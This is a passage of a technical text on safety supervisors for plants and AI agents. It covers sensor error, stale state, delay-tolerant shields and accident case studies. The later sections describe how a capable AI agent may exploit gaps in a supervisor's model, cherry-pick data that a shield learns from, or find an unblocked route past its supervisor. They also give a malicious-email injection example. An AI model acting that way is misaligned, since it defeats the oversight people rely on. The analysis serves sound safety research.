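A supervisor that knows only x̂ can't evaluate this expression at x. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derive a condition that the supervisor can check. They assume that x̂ is never more than ε away from x, and that F, G and α(h) change by at most L_F, L_G and L_α, respectively, per unit of distance between two states.

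1. Replacing x with x̂ changes F by at most εL_F and α(h) by at most εL_α.
2. It changes G by at most εL_G. Because G multiplies the control, it changes G(x)u by at most εL_G‖u‖, where ‖u‖ is the size of the control.
3. The true value of the expression is therefore at least its value at x̂ minus ε(L_F + L_α + L_G‖u‖).

The barrier condition is then sure to hold at the true state if

F(x̂) + G(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε(L_F + L_α + L_G‖u‖).

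The right-hand side is a penalty for uncertainty. It is zero when ε = 0, and it grows with both the error bound and the size of the control. A large control is riskier because any error in the supervisor's estimate of its effect grows in proportion to the control.

For the braking car, suppose that only the distance is uncertain. F and G depend only on the speed, so the penalty comes from α(h) alone and amounts to subtracting ε from the reported distance. With ε = 5 m, the car must be braking fully by the time the reported distance reaches 45 m, so that it still has the 40 m it needs if the sensor reads 5 m too far. If the speed is uncertain too, the penalty also grows with the braking force, because the effect of the brakes on h depends on the speed.

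The stricter condition can be impossible to satisfy. If G(x̂) is no larger than εL_G, increasing the control raises the penalty at least as much as it could help. The system is then safe only if its own motion already satisfies the condition. Dean and colleagues note that engineers often add a *slack variable*, which lets the software violate the condition at a penalty so that it always finds an answer. The supervisor keeps running, but the guarantee may no longer hold.

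They tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance, with a safe set that limits how far and how fast it tilts. In one test, they subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured tilt angle. In another, a program trained on 800 labelled images estimated position and tilt from virtual camera images. In both tests, the Segway left the safe set with the ordinary barrier function but stayed inside with the measurement-robust version, which used ε = 0.2.

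The evidence is limited. For each test, the paper shows one run of each method from the same starting point. The researchers estimated L_F, L_G and L_α by sampling points on a grid instead of proving bounds. In the robust run with the camera, the largest estimation error was 0.201, slightly above the assumed maximum of 0.2, so the theorem didn't strictly cover that run, although the Segway stayed safe.

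### Learned perception and the error bound

The error bound ε is a world assumption, like the braking rate b. It describes how the sensor performs in its surroundings, and the proof does not check it. If engineers assume that the car's distance sensor is off by at most 5 m but it reads 8 m too far, the supervisor brakes fully at a reported 45 m, when the true distance is 37 m. The car then hits the obstacle at √(400 − 370) ≈ 5.5 m/s.

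It is particularly hard to justify for software that has learned to interpret images. Developers usually measure the average error of such software, but the theorem needs a bound on the error in every state of the safe set. An average can be small even if the software is badly wrong in a few situations. Dean and colleagues suggest a bound of the form

error at x ≤ Lγ + σ/√n,

where n is the number of training examples from states within a distance γ of x, and the constants L and σ depend on the learning method and the noise in the data. Four times as many examples nearby halve the last term, and with no examples nearby there is no bound at all. Developers should therefore collect the most data where the barrier condition leaves the least room for error.

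This result assumes that the image depends only on the system's state and that each image determines the state. But a camera's image also depends on low sun, rain and dirt on the lens, none of which appear in a state made up of distance and speed. Software that has processed thousands of pictures taken at 40 m may still get that distance wrong when the sun is behind the obstacle. The second assumption also rules out look-alike states such as the block and the box.

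Some recent designs still leave measurement error out of the barrier condition. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for laboratories where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, places a barrier-function filter between the AI and the equipment. It lists sensor failures that corrupt the system's estimate of the laboratory's state as a risk, but the filter's formula uses the exact state and has no term for ε. Because laboratory equipment carries out commands one at a time, the framework also simulates and tests each operation beforehand and checks the resulting state afterwards. The final check can catch a robot that failed to move, but it may repeat the original error if it relies on the same faulty sensor.

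A probabilistic bound doesn't easily solve this problem either. Zhong and Zhu show that if the chance of an assumption failing at each step has a known limit, the chance of leaving the safe set is at most the sum of these limits over all the steps. Suppose a sensor delivers ten readings a second, and each has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding its error bound. After 10,000 readings, or about 17 minutes, the sum reaches 1 and the theorem no longer limits the risk, though the true risk may be much lower. Zhong and Zhu add that a failure nobody included in the model has no known probability.

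### The Lion Air accident of 2018

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight JT610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's notice *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. The accident shows what can happen when an automatic function relies on a single sensor, although it involved no containment proof.

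The aircraft had a function called MCAS, which automatically pitched the nose down based on the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing loses lift. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), traces the loss of control to a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, the only source of data for MCAS. The previous flight had similar problems, but its crew reported them incompletely and nobody fixed the fault.

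With one sensor, MCAS could not tell whether the nose was too high or the sensor was faulty. Pushing the nose down helps in the first case and is dangerous in the second, so the design depended on the pilots to notice and counteract a false activation. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing had followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The investigators found that the assumptions about pilots were wrong, especially because MCAS activated repeatedly, and that relying on one sensor had made the system vulnerable to false readings.

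The sensor was only part of the explanation, as investigators identified nine contributing factors, according to *KNKT Reveals Factors Contributing to Lion Air Crash* (Nuralam, 2019). Antara News' *Benang kusut penyebab jatuhnya Lion Air JT 610* quotes the committee's chairman as saying that avoiding any one of them might have prevented the accident. Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* reports that Boeing had redesigned how the angle-of-attack sensors work with MCAS by the time the final report appeared.

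### What a second sensor adds

With a second sensor, a supervisor can tell that the readings disagree but not which one is wrong, so it still needs an action that is safe whichever sensor is right. For the braking car, it can use the shorter of the two distances. A function such as MCAS could switch itself off and alert the pilots, provided they can fly safely without it. With three sensors, the supervisor can take the middle reading, which is reliable as long as at least two sensors are working.

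How much a second sensor helps depends on whether the sensors fail independently. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong on a given flight. If the errors are independent, both sensors are wrong on one flight in a million. If instead a tenth of the faults have a cause that affects every sensor at once, such as ice or a calibration mistake, both are wrong on about one flight in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Adding a third sensor of the same type doesn't reduce that figure, because the shared cause affects it too.

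Sensors of different types can also mislead a supervisor together, as those for wheel speed and shock absorber compression did at Warsaw. Two cameras with separate wiring and power supplies can both miss a worker in a yellow vest if their software was trained on the same pictures. Engineers who multiply the failure rates of two sensors assume that nothing in the plant or its surroundings makes both more likely to fail together, and they need evidence for that assumption as much as for ε.

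## When the supervisor acts on old information

A *stale state* is a record of the plant that was correct when the sensor took the reading but is out of date by the time the supervisor acts on it.

Suppose the braking car's sensors are perfect, but each reading reaches the supervisor half a second late. At 20 m/s the car covers 10 m in that time, so when the supervisor receives the reading "40 m", the obstacle is only 30 m away. The supervisor immediately brakes at 5 m/s², but the car still hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 m/s, or 36 km/h.

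A sensor that always read 10 m too far would cause the same crash, but engineers could find that fault with a tape measure. A delayed reading would show no error if they compared it with the distance at the moment the sensor took it. A half-second delay makes the reading wrong by 10 m at 20 m/s and 5 m at 10 m/s, but causes no error when the car is parked, so a test on a parked car wouldn't reveal it either.

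### Where the delay comes from

A supervisor can fall behind the plant in several ways:

- *Delayed observation*: the reading or report takes time to arrive, as in the example above.
- *Lost messages*: if the sensor sends ten readings a second and five in a row go missing, the newest one is at least half a second old.
- *Delayed commands*: the supervisor's information is current, but its order takes half a second to reach the brakes. The car again has only 30 m left when it starts to slow down.
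- *Change between check and action*: the supervisor approves an action, and the plant changes before the action takes effect. The restaurant's till had this problem when staff cancelled a sale while the payment request was still on its way to the processor.

Delays add together, so if the readings and the brake command each take half a second, the car has 20 m left when it starts braking and hits the obstacle at √(400 − 200) ≈ 14 m/s.

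A supervisor can allow for a delay if the designers know how long it can be. Suppose the readings arrive half a second late and nothing else is delayed. At a steady 20 m/s, the supervisor has to brake at a reported 50 m, because the car needs 40 m to stop and has already covered 10 m since the reading. But the driver may have accelerated during that half second. At 2 m/s², the car would now be doing 21 m/s, would need 44.1 m to stop and would have covered 10.25 m, so a supervisor that can't rule this out has to brake at a reported 54.35 m. If it keeps a record of the driver's recent pedal commands, it can wait until 50 m when the driver hasn't accelerated.

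### Why the classical proof needs current information

In the Ramadge–Wonham theory, the supervisor and the plant take every step together. Rashidinejad, Reniers and Fabian (2021), in *Networked Supervisory Control Synthesis of Timed Discrete-Event Systems*, call this assumption full synchronization and point out that it fails when the two communicate over a network. The supervisor from the fixed-point calculation permits a controllable event if it leads from the present state to a state in W. If the supervisor's record shows an earlier state, it checks where the event would lead from that state instead of the present one.

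A few events in Gu and Zhu's two-phase rollout, where the supervisor can refuse the final *publish* command, show how this happens.

1. A release is ready, and there is no freeze. The supervisor's record agrees.
2. An incident freezes all releases. The report of it is still on its way, so the record continues to show no freeze.
3. The agent proposes *publish*. From the recorded state, this leads to a safe state, so the supervisor permits it.
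4. The release goes live during a freeze, which is a forbidden state.
5. The report of the incident arrives.

The supervisor would have refused at step 3 if the report had arrived before the agent's proposal. The containment proof is correct. It shows that the supervised model never publishes during a freeze, but in the model, an incident and the supervisor's record of it happen in a single step.

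Rashidinejad and colleagues construct similar sequences for three kinds of fault. In one, the supervisor has not yet received the report of an uncontrollable event. In another, two messages arrive in the wrong order, and the supervisor permits an event that it would have blocked if they had arrived in the right order. In the third, the supervisor's permission arrives one clock tick late, after the plant has moved to a state where the permitted event is harmful. Their examples end in states from which the plant can never finish its task, rather than in forbidden states, but a delay can lead to either in the same way.

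Some plants tolerate delay without any change to the supervisor. Rashidinejad and colleagues credit Balemi with a sufficient condition for this, *delay insensitivity*, under which no uncontrollable event makes a previously acceptable command unacceptable. The first model of the factory press meets this condition if the supervisor itself issues the commands to start the press and open the gate. The supervisor then waits only for reports that the press has finished, and a late report just keeps the gate locked longer than necessary. The release agent fails the condition because an incident makes *publish* unacceptable.

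Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of Networked Control with Imperfect Communication Channels*, describe a related test for plants with several supervisors that report events to each other. It separates the events that must be reported promptly from those whose reports can wait. An engineer could apply the same distinction to the release agent, because a late report that the tests have passed only delays a release, while a late report of an incident can allow a release that the incident should have blocked.

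### Adding the network to the model

*Networked supervisory control* adds communication to the plant model. An *observation channel* carries reports from the plant to the supervisor, and a *control channel* carries commands back. The designers assume a maximum message delay. Zhu and colleagues explain that this limit usually also serves as a time-out, so any message that has not arrived by then counts as lost in the theory.

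In *Online State Estimation for Supervisor Synthesis in Discrete-Event Systems with Communication Delays and Losses* (Hou, Ji and colleagues, 2022), each state of the enlarged model includes the states of the plant and the supervisor, the reports and commands in transit, the command now in force, and how many reports and how many commands have been lost in a row. Delays and consecutive losses have upper limits, so the number of states is finite and a computer can still search them.

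Rashidinejad and colleagues replace each controllable event with three: the supervisor sends permission, the event happens in the plant, and the supervisor receives a report of it. The supervisor controls only the first, so everything that may happen before the next report counts as uncontrollable. It must also make the same decision in all states that it can't tell apart, as it must when a sensor is missing. Their algorithm then removes bad states from this larger model, much as the original calculation did, and produces the most permissive supervisor that handles the delays.

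An older approach asks whether a given specification K can survive the delays at all. Zhu and colleagues describe a condition called *network controllability*, for commands that may arrive up to M events late. Let s be an acceptable sequence of events, and write s₋ᵢ for s without its last i events. If the plant can produce the event σ after s, then sσ must be acceptable whenever

σ is uncontrollable, or s₋ᵢσ ∈ K for some i from 1 to M.

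An event that was acceptable at any of the last M points must still be acceptable now, because an old permission may still be in force. The release agent fails this condition for M = 1 because *publish* is acceptable just before the incident but not just after it. With M = 0, the condition becomes ordinary controllability. With delays, K can fail the condition even if the supervisor can block every event in the plant.

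A matching condition, *network observability*, extends the observability condition for missing sensors to late and lost reports. A supervisor that enforces exactly K exists if and only if K satisfies both conditions. If K fails either one, the designers can't use this theory to find a smaller specification to enforce instead.

These models also differ on what the plant does while it waits for a command. In the model of Hou and colleagues, the plant follows the last command it received. In the model of Rashidinejad and colleagues, the plant can carry out a controllable event only if a permission for it has arrived, and an unused permission expires at the next tick of the clock. If the supervisor withdraws its permission to publish and that message is lost, a plant that follows its last command may still publish, whereas a plant with expiring permissions stops without needing the message. For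 a car, the expiry would also have to apply the brakes, because the car keeps rolling when permission to drive expires.

Designers also have to choose how to measure delay. Many of these papers use the number of events that happen while a message is in transit. Hou and Li (2023), in *Distributed Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Timed Discrete-Event Systems with Communication Delays and Losses*, object that a limit on this number is hard to determine because the time between events varies. During a busy rollout, ten events might happen in a second, and overnight there might be none for hours. Hou and Li count clock ticks instead, for a group of supervisors that exchange reports over unreliable channels.

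The limit on message delay is another assumption about the world. Zhu and colleagues report a proof that if messages between two controllers can take arbitrarily long, no algorithm can decide in general whether two controllers exist that together meet a given set of responsiveness requirements.

### Shields that allow for delay

Cano Córdoba and colleagues build delay into the game that defines a shield. Information may reach the shield up to δ time steps late, so at step n it may have to check an action when the last state it received is from step n − δ. It also has a record of the δ actions it has allowed since then. From the old state and these actions, it can compute every state the plant might be in now, one for each way the environment could have behaved in the meantime. An action is safe only if the shield can still win the game from all of these states.

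This memory makes the calculation take a lot of computation. If the car can accelerate, brake or coast at each step, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible lists of pending actions for a delay of three steps, and each may need a different decision in the same observed state. The researchers' algorithm solves the game without delay first, then with a delay of one step, then two, and so on. If the shield loses from a state with a short delay, it also loses from that state with a longer one, so the algorithm can discard the state before moving to the next delay.

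In the worst case, computation time still grows exponentially with the delay δ, as |S|^δ, where |S| is the number of states. The measured times were much lower. The researchers' model of two cars at a crossing has 51 positions and 21 speeds for each car, or about 1.1 million joint states. Computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of one step, 48 for two and 167 for three. For a second model, of a car and a pedestrian, it took 0.8 seconds without delay and 9, 34 and 119 seconds for delays of one, two and three steps.

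The team tested these shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, using time steps of 0.5 seconds and a standard automated driver that they had made more reckless. At the crossing, the shield had to prevent a collision no matter how the other car braked or accelerated. With no delay in its information, the shield braked the car continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, it started to brake earlier and often switched on and off several times, because it prepared for the worst the other car could have done, which usually didn't happen. No collisions occurred in any of the situations they tried.

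In the pedestrian scenario, people can move 1 m per step in any direction. With a delay of three steps, someone may be 3 m closer to the car than the shield's information indicates, so the shield brakes to allow for this. The simulated car never violated the safety specification here either, but it occasionally reached states where the shield had no safe action to choose.

The simulated car sometimes left the part of the model that the proof covers. In the game itself, this can't happen if the shield starts in a winning state. The researchers attribute it to the rounding of positions and speeds in their model, which they had tried to make conservative by overestimating acceleration and underestimating braking power. The car stayed safe when this happened, but the proof did not guarantee that it would.

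A simpler experiment measured how much the extra caution reduces performance. A robot collects treasures in a grid while a child chases it, and the shield must prevent them from colliding. Each figure in the table is an average over 100 runs of 2,000 steps.

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures collected | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Shield interventions | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |

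With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 37% fewer treasures than without delay. The older the shield's information, the farther it has to keep the robot from the child's last known position.

When this shield replaces an unsafe action, it picks the alternative likely to leave the robot the most steps from an unsafe state. The researchers also tried a version that picks the state from which the robot could tolerate the longest delay. The results were similar, with scores falling from 41.3 to 27.5, and the two versions usually chose the same action.

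*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops this work, includes a game with a state that is only a fixed number of steps from danger but tolerates an arbitrarily long delay. A car parked a metre from a cliff is in such a state, because staying parked is safe however old the supervisor's information is.

### Check and action in software agents

Old information is dangerous when it is in the record that Gu and Zhu's kernel uses to check an AI agent's proposals. If that record is current, the agent can safely work with old information. For example, a language model might spend a minute on a plan and then propose a release that was acceptable when it began but no longer is. The kernel would refuse the release, and the agent would lose only the time and cost of another attempt.

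The kernel's record has to keep matching the system at every step, and Gu and Zhu derive three timing requirements from this:

- The kernel must handle proposals and outside events one at a time, so that it checks each action and records it in the same state. Suppose two agents each propose a deployment and there is only one approval. If the kernel checks both proposals before it records either, both find the approval unspent, and two deployments go ahead on one approval.
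- An admitted action must take effect together with the kernel's update, with no outside event in between. Otherwise an incident can freeze releases after the kernel has admitted *publish* but before the release goes live.
- The kernel must not record an event before it has happened. If it records the end of a freeze as soon as someone schedules it, the agent may publish while the freeze is still in force.

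The reporting rule for outside events also requires each report to arrive before the kernel admits the next action, whether the event is an incident or the completion of a rollout already under way.

The kernel cannot detect that an incident report is late. The model allows an incident at any time, including just after a release, so a late report doesn't trigger the stop for events that the model rules out. Suppose the true order was "incident, publish" and the report arrived after the publish. The kernel's log then shows "publish, incident", which is a legal sequence. An auditor could find the violation only by comparing the log with the time at which the incident began.

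An event that nobody reports leaves even less evidence, because a broken reporting channel looks the same as a day with no incidents. One remedy is for the source to confirm regularly that there is no freeze, so that the kernel can stop admitting releases when the confirmations stop. Gu and Zhu suggest that the kernel ask the source directly before admitting a release.

Such a query makes the information much fresher, but it doesn't meet the second timing requirement by itself. The source may return "no freeze" a moment before someone declares one. Designers could prevent this by having the deployment service hold a lock while it publishes, so that a freeze can take effect only before publishing starts or after it ends. The lock works because a freeze is an entry in a computer system and can be delayed for a fraction of a second. A pedestrian about to step into the road can't be made to wait,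 so a car's supervisor has to rely on distance and speed instead.

### The Tempe crash of 2018

Software can also take too long to interpret information that arrived on time. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Herzberg was crossing the road outside a crosswalk and, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, walking a bicycle. The crash shows how a system can detect an object and still lack a usable record of where it is going, although it did not involve a failed containment proof.

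NBC Boston reports that the car was travelling at about 40 miles per hour and that its software could classify an object as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" instead, so it could not predict the pedestrian's path correctly. To predict a path, software has to compare an object's positions at different times. A tracker that discarded the earlier positions whenever the label changed would have to start again each time, even if the sensors had measured every position correctly.

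WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian In Fatal Crash* reports that the software identified Herzberg as a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to brake safely. At 40 miles per hour, or about 18 m/s, a car travels about 21 m in that time. Braking at 5 m/s², as in the braking-car example, it would need about 32 m to stop.

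The system's designers had made no provision for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk, so a faster computer alone would not have fixed it. This omitted hazard caused the delay. The human operator, who was supposed to take over in such a situation, was watching a television programme, according to police findings that WNYC cites. The NTSB's list of contributing factors includes Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators, the pedestrian's impairment and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

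## How modelling gaps combine into harm

At Tempe, an omitted hazard and a late prediction contributed to the same crash. Gaps like these can lead to harm in a chain of steps:

1. An omission, a sensor error or a delay makes the supervisor's record of the plant wrong.
2. Because of the wrong record, the supervisor permits a harmful action, blocks a helpful one or carries out a harmful one itself.
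3. The action changes the plant, sometimes to a state that the model can't represent.
4. The supervisor bases its next decision on a record that is now even further from the truth.

STPA's process model covers the first two steps. The last two explain why a small error can grow.

### How a correct supervisor passes an error on

In Gu and Zhu's database example, a translation error leads the supervisor to record a deletion in staging while the tool deletes the production database. Suppose another rule lets the agent delete the production backups only while the production database exists. The supervisor still has that database on record, so it permits the agent to delete the backups too. The company could have restored its data after the first deletion but can't after the second, even though the supervisor applied its rules correctly both times.

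The transfer theorem doesn't cover the second deletion, even if the interface translates that request perfectly. Condition A2 applies only while the real state matches the model state, so after one mismatch the theorem guarantees nothing about any later step.

*Cognitive Admission Control* (2026), a paper on checking the actions of AI agents, distinguishes between the live state of the outside world, the supervisor's snapshot of it and the agent's belief about it. Each snapshot describes a set of possible outside states, which must include the live state. A snapshot that contradicts itself describes no possible state, so the supervisor rejects it. This check would catch a record that lists a database as both present and deleted, but it would miss the error above, because "production present, staging deleted" is false but consistent. Even if the agent had learned from an error message that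 production was gone, the supervisor would still check requests against its own snapshot.

Wrong assumptions can also make a supervisor block too much. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a shield may block useful behaviour when the real environment violates its assumptions. If the system can safely wait, such blocking is only a nuisance, but at Warsaw the interlock blocked the devices that would have slowed the aircraft.

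### Several errors in one braking manoeuvre

The braking car shows how errors combine. Suppose its distance sensor reads 5 m too far and each reading arrives half a second late. At 20 m/s, the supervisor brakes when the sensor reads 40 m, but the obstacle is only 40 − 5 − 10 = 25 m away. The car hits it at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 25) ≈ 12.2 m/s. If the road is also wet and limits braking to 3 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², the impact speed is √(400 − 2 × 3 × 25) ≈ 15.8 m/s.

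| Error | Distance left when braking starts | Braking rate | Square of impact speed | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 35 m | 5 m/s² | 50 | 7.1 m/s |
| Delay | 30 m | 5 m/s² | 100 | 10 m/s |
| Wet road | 40 m | 3 m/s² | 160 | 12.6 m/s |
| Bias and delay | 25 m | 5 m/s² | 150 | 12.2 m/s |
| All three | 25 m | 3 m/s² | 250 | 15.8 m/s |

The square of the impact speed is a better measure of severity than the speed itself, because the energy of an impact is proportional to it. The squares for bias and delay add exactly (50 + 100 = 150), because both errors only reduce the braking distance, and on a dry road each lost metre adds 2 × 5 = 10 to the square.

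Together, the wet road and the 15 lost metres give 250, less than the 310 obtained by adding their separate effects of 160 and 150. Braking is weaker on a wet road, so each lost metre adds only 6, and the 15 lost metres add 90 instead of 150.

Errors can also do more harm together than their separate effects suggest, so testing them one at a time can miss a collision. Suppose the designers add a 12 m margin, so the supervisor brakes at a reported 52 m. On a dry road, the car then stops in time with the bias alone (47 m left) or the delay alone (42 m left). With both, it has only 37 m left and hits the obstacle at √(400 − 370) ≈ 5.5 m/s.

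### When the fallback action does the harm

A *fallback action* is the action a supervisor takes when it blocks another action or when something has gone wrong. It is safe only in certain states, and the supervisor has to use a record that may be wrong to determine whether the plant is in one of them.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries. The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical causes, and Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of its findings. The case involved no containment proof, but the findings trace the chain almost second by second:

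- A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit the pedestrian first and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi's software had tracked both of them and checked whether either would cross its own route, but it did not consider that they might collide with each other.
- After that collision, the software tracked the pedestrian only intermittently. It began to brake a quarter of a second before impact, because it detected that something occupied the space ahead, and hit her at 18.6 mph.
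- She was lying on the road, where the taxi's laser sensors could detect little more than a raised leg. The software wrongly concluded that the impact was on the side of the car.
- After a frontal impact, the taxi would have made an emergency stop. After a side impact, its fallback was to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software didn't accept the position.
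- The taxi stood still for less than a tenth of a second before it drove off with the pedestrian underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.

The decisive error was about where the impact had occurred. The failure to recognise a person did not cause the pull-over, because the software chose the same response for a pedestrian as for any other object that wasn't a vehicle. Exponent found no hardware or software failure that could have contributed.

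*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) identifies two successive losses of information. The software lost track of the pedestrian after the Nissan hit her, and when the car started to pull over, the software no longer took into account that the car had just run over a presumed pedestrian.

Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the term means only a stable stopped condition, and doesn't guarantee that the risk is as low as it could be. Remote assistants connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that the designers may have favoured moving because critics had attacked Cruise for taxis that blocked traffic. He argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby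 is, including anyone who may be underneath it.

Exponent and Koopman differ on whether the taxi could have avoided the first impact. Exponent concludes that it might not have been able to, while Koopman stresses Exponent's own calculation that braking when the pedestrian landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have prevented contact. They largely agree about the pull-over. Exponent says an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

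The software couldn't reliably distinguish a side impact from a person under the car. Staying put would have been acceptable in both situations, though it would have blocked a lane, whereas no action was safe in both situations in the earlier example of the concrete block and the cardboard box. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that the updated software would have kept the car stationary. The company estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles.

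The pedestrian's body resisted the taxi's motion, and one wheel turned at a different rate from the others. A check on the wheels detected the mismatch and finally stopped the taxi. According to Koopman, the taxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The check used no information about pedestrians, so the errors in tracking her didn't affect it.

### Why a capable agent may find the gaps

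Nobody at Cruise was looking for a situation that would defeat the software. An AI agent under supervision may find such situations without looking for them specifically, simply because it searches for good plans. The argument has four steps:

1. A maximally permissive supervisor allows everything that the model doesn't show to be unsafe, including plans whose harm the model omits.
2. The agent compares many permitted plans and picks the one that scores best on its task.
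3. Some harmful plans score well because they skip a precaution, such as slowing down beside parked cars or asking someone before overwriting a file.
4. The agent therefore picks harmful plans more often than chance, and comparing more plans makes this more likely.

Suppose one permitted plan in 10,000 is harmful. An agent that picks a plan at random causes harm 0.01% of the time. Now suppose the agent draws 1,000 plans independently and picks the one that scores best. The probability that at least one of them is harmful is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%. If harmful plans always score best, the agent picks a harmful plan whenever it draws one, so harm is about 950 times as likely as with a random choice. With 10,000 draws, the probability of harm is about 63%.

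The argument depends on step 3. If a plan's score is unrelated to whether it is harmful, the risk stays at 0.01% however many plans the agent compares. If harmful plans usually score badly, for instance because a crash also ruins the delivery, comparing more plans makes harm less likely. A designer therefore has to check whether the omitted hazards lie along shortcuts. The supervisor has already removed shortcuts with hazards that its model includes, so any dangerous shortcuts left among the best plans involve hazards the model omits.

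### Evidence from learned models

A closely related problem in reinforcement learning is called *model exploitation*. An agent often learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. *RENEW* (2026) describes how the agent can then find events that the model predicts wrongly, and use them to achieve high predicted rewards that it wouldn't get in the real environment.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this possibility is hard to eliminate. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward expected from policy π. Let T be the true description of the environment and T′ the agent's model. The pair is *exploitable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

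J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

So π is better in reality, but the model ranks π′ higher. For environments with finitely many states and actions, the paper shows that such policies exist whenever the model ranks any policies differently from reality. It assumes that neither the model nor reality ranks all policies as equal, and that the agent can vary the probabilities of its actions at least slightly in every direction. The main idea is that some small change to a policy will raise the expected reward in the model and lower it in reality, unless the two always agree on which changes are improvements.

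The theorem doesn't show that the misranking is large or that an agent will find it. The paper also gives a limit on its size. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ, and the agent plans about H steps ahead. If one policy scores higher in the model and the other scores higher in reality, the two margins can't both exceed H²δ. With δ = 0.001, this limit is 0.1 for 10 steps and 10 for 100 steps, which are 1% and 10% of the highest possible total reward.

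The experimental evidence is mixed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites robotics research in which controllers optimised in simulation routinely exploited differences between simulated and real physics. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which tests a planner that uses a learned model, found little sign of exploitation on a task called Acrobot Swingup. Predicted rewards were close to actual rewards over ten test episodes for each of three training runs. The paper attributes this to the planner looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which fits the theoretical limit. But this was one task, and the learned models for other tasks may be less accurate.

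These results are about errors in the agent's own model, while step 3 of the argument is about errors in the supervisor's model. An agent with an accurate model could still choose a harmful plan if neither its score nor the supervisor's rules account for the harm. The closest parallel so far is the delivery robot of Conner and colleagues, where the algorithm met its specification by making an assumption false. No learning agent was involved, but a search found a gap that its designers hadn't intended.

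An agent can also exploit how a supervisor learns. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a shield that estimates unknown facts about the plant from observations. The shield hides the values of past observations from the agent, because an agent that saw them could "engage in cherry-picking". Suppose a car's supervisor estimates the braking rate from ten noisy tests. If the agent could see the results and choose which three to use, it could pick the three highest. The supervisor would then overestimate the braking rate and intervene too late, even if the tests were accurate on average.

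### What a proof over all actions still guarantees

The argument about 1,000 candidates doesn't apply to harms that the model includes. If a proof covers every possible action, no permitted plan leads to a forbidden state of the model, so an agent that searches a million plans won't find one that does.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) builds on this principle. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a proof that the call respects an agreed contract in every case the tool models allow. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the call only if the proof is correct.

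The main example is a travel agency's agent that arranges a family trip. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the passport only to the consulate. In an illustrative session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission but has no rating yet. Later, it receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport to another address. No correct proof exists for either call, so the Airlock rejects both without having to detect the conflict of interest or the malicious email.

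The theorems depend on assumptions about the tools and the agent's isolation, but not about the agent itself, so they hold for every agent, including a hostile one. Engineers can therefore justify the assumptions once and reuse that justification for a more capable agent.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a similar guarantee when the model is learned from data. Its shield rules out any policy that would be unsafe in at least one environment within a range around the learned model. With high confidence, this keeps the agent safe in the true environment during and after learning. The range accounts for errors in the model's probabilities, but not for variables missing from the model.

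These guarantees answer the optimisation argument only for harms that the models and rules include. In the travel example, a language model rates the hotels from photos and reviews, and the contract treats its rating as true. An agent that compares a thousand hotels may find one whose photos are misleading enough to earn an undeserved 8. The proof for that booking would be correct even though the family would get a bad hotel. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement can't repair an agreement with the wrong terms.

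The risk from a false isolation assumption also depends on how capable the agent is. In Gu and Zhu's example, the direct route to the deployment service is either open or closed, whichever agent is running. If it is open, a weak agent may never find it, but a capable one may find it the first time its usual route fails. Years of safe operation with weaker agents are therefore poor evidence that the route is closed.

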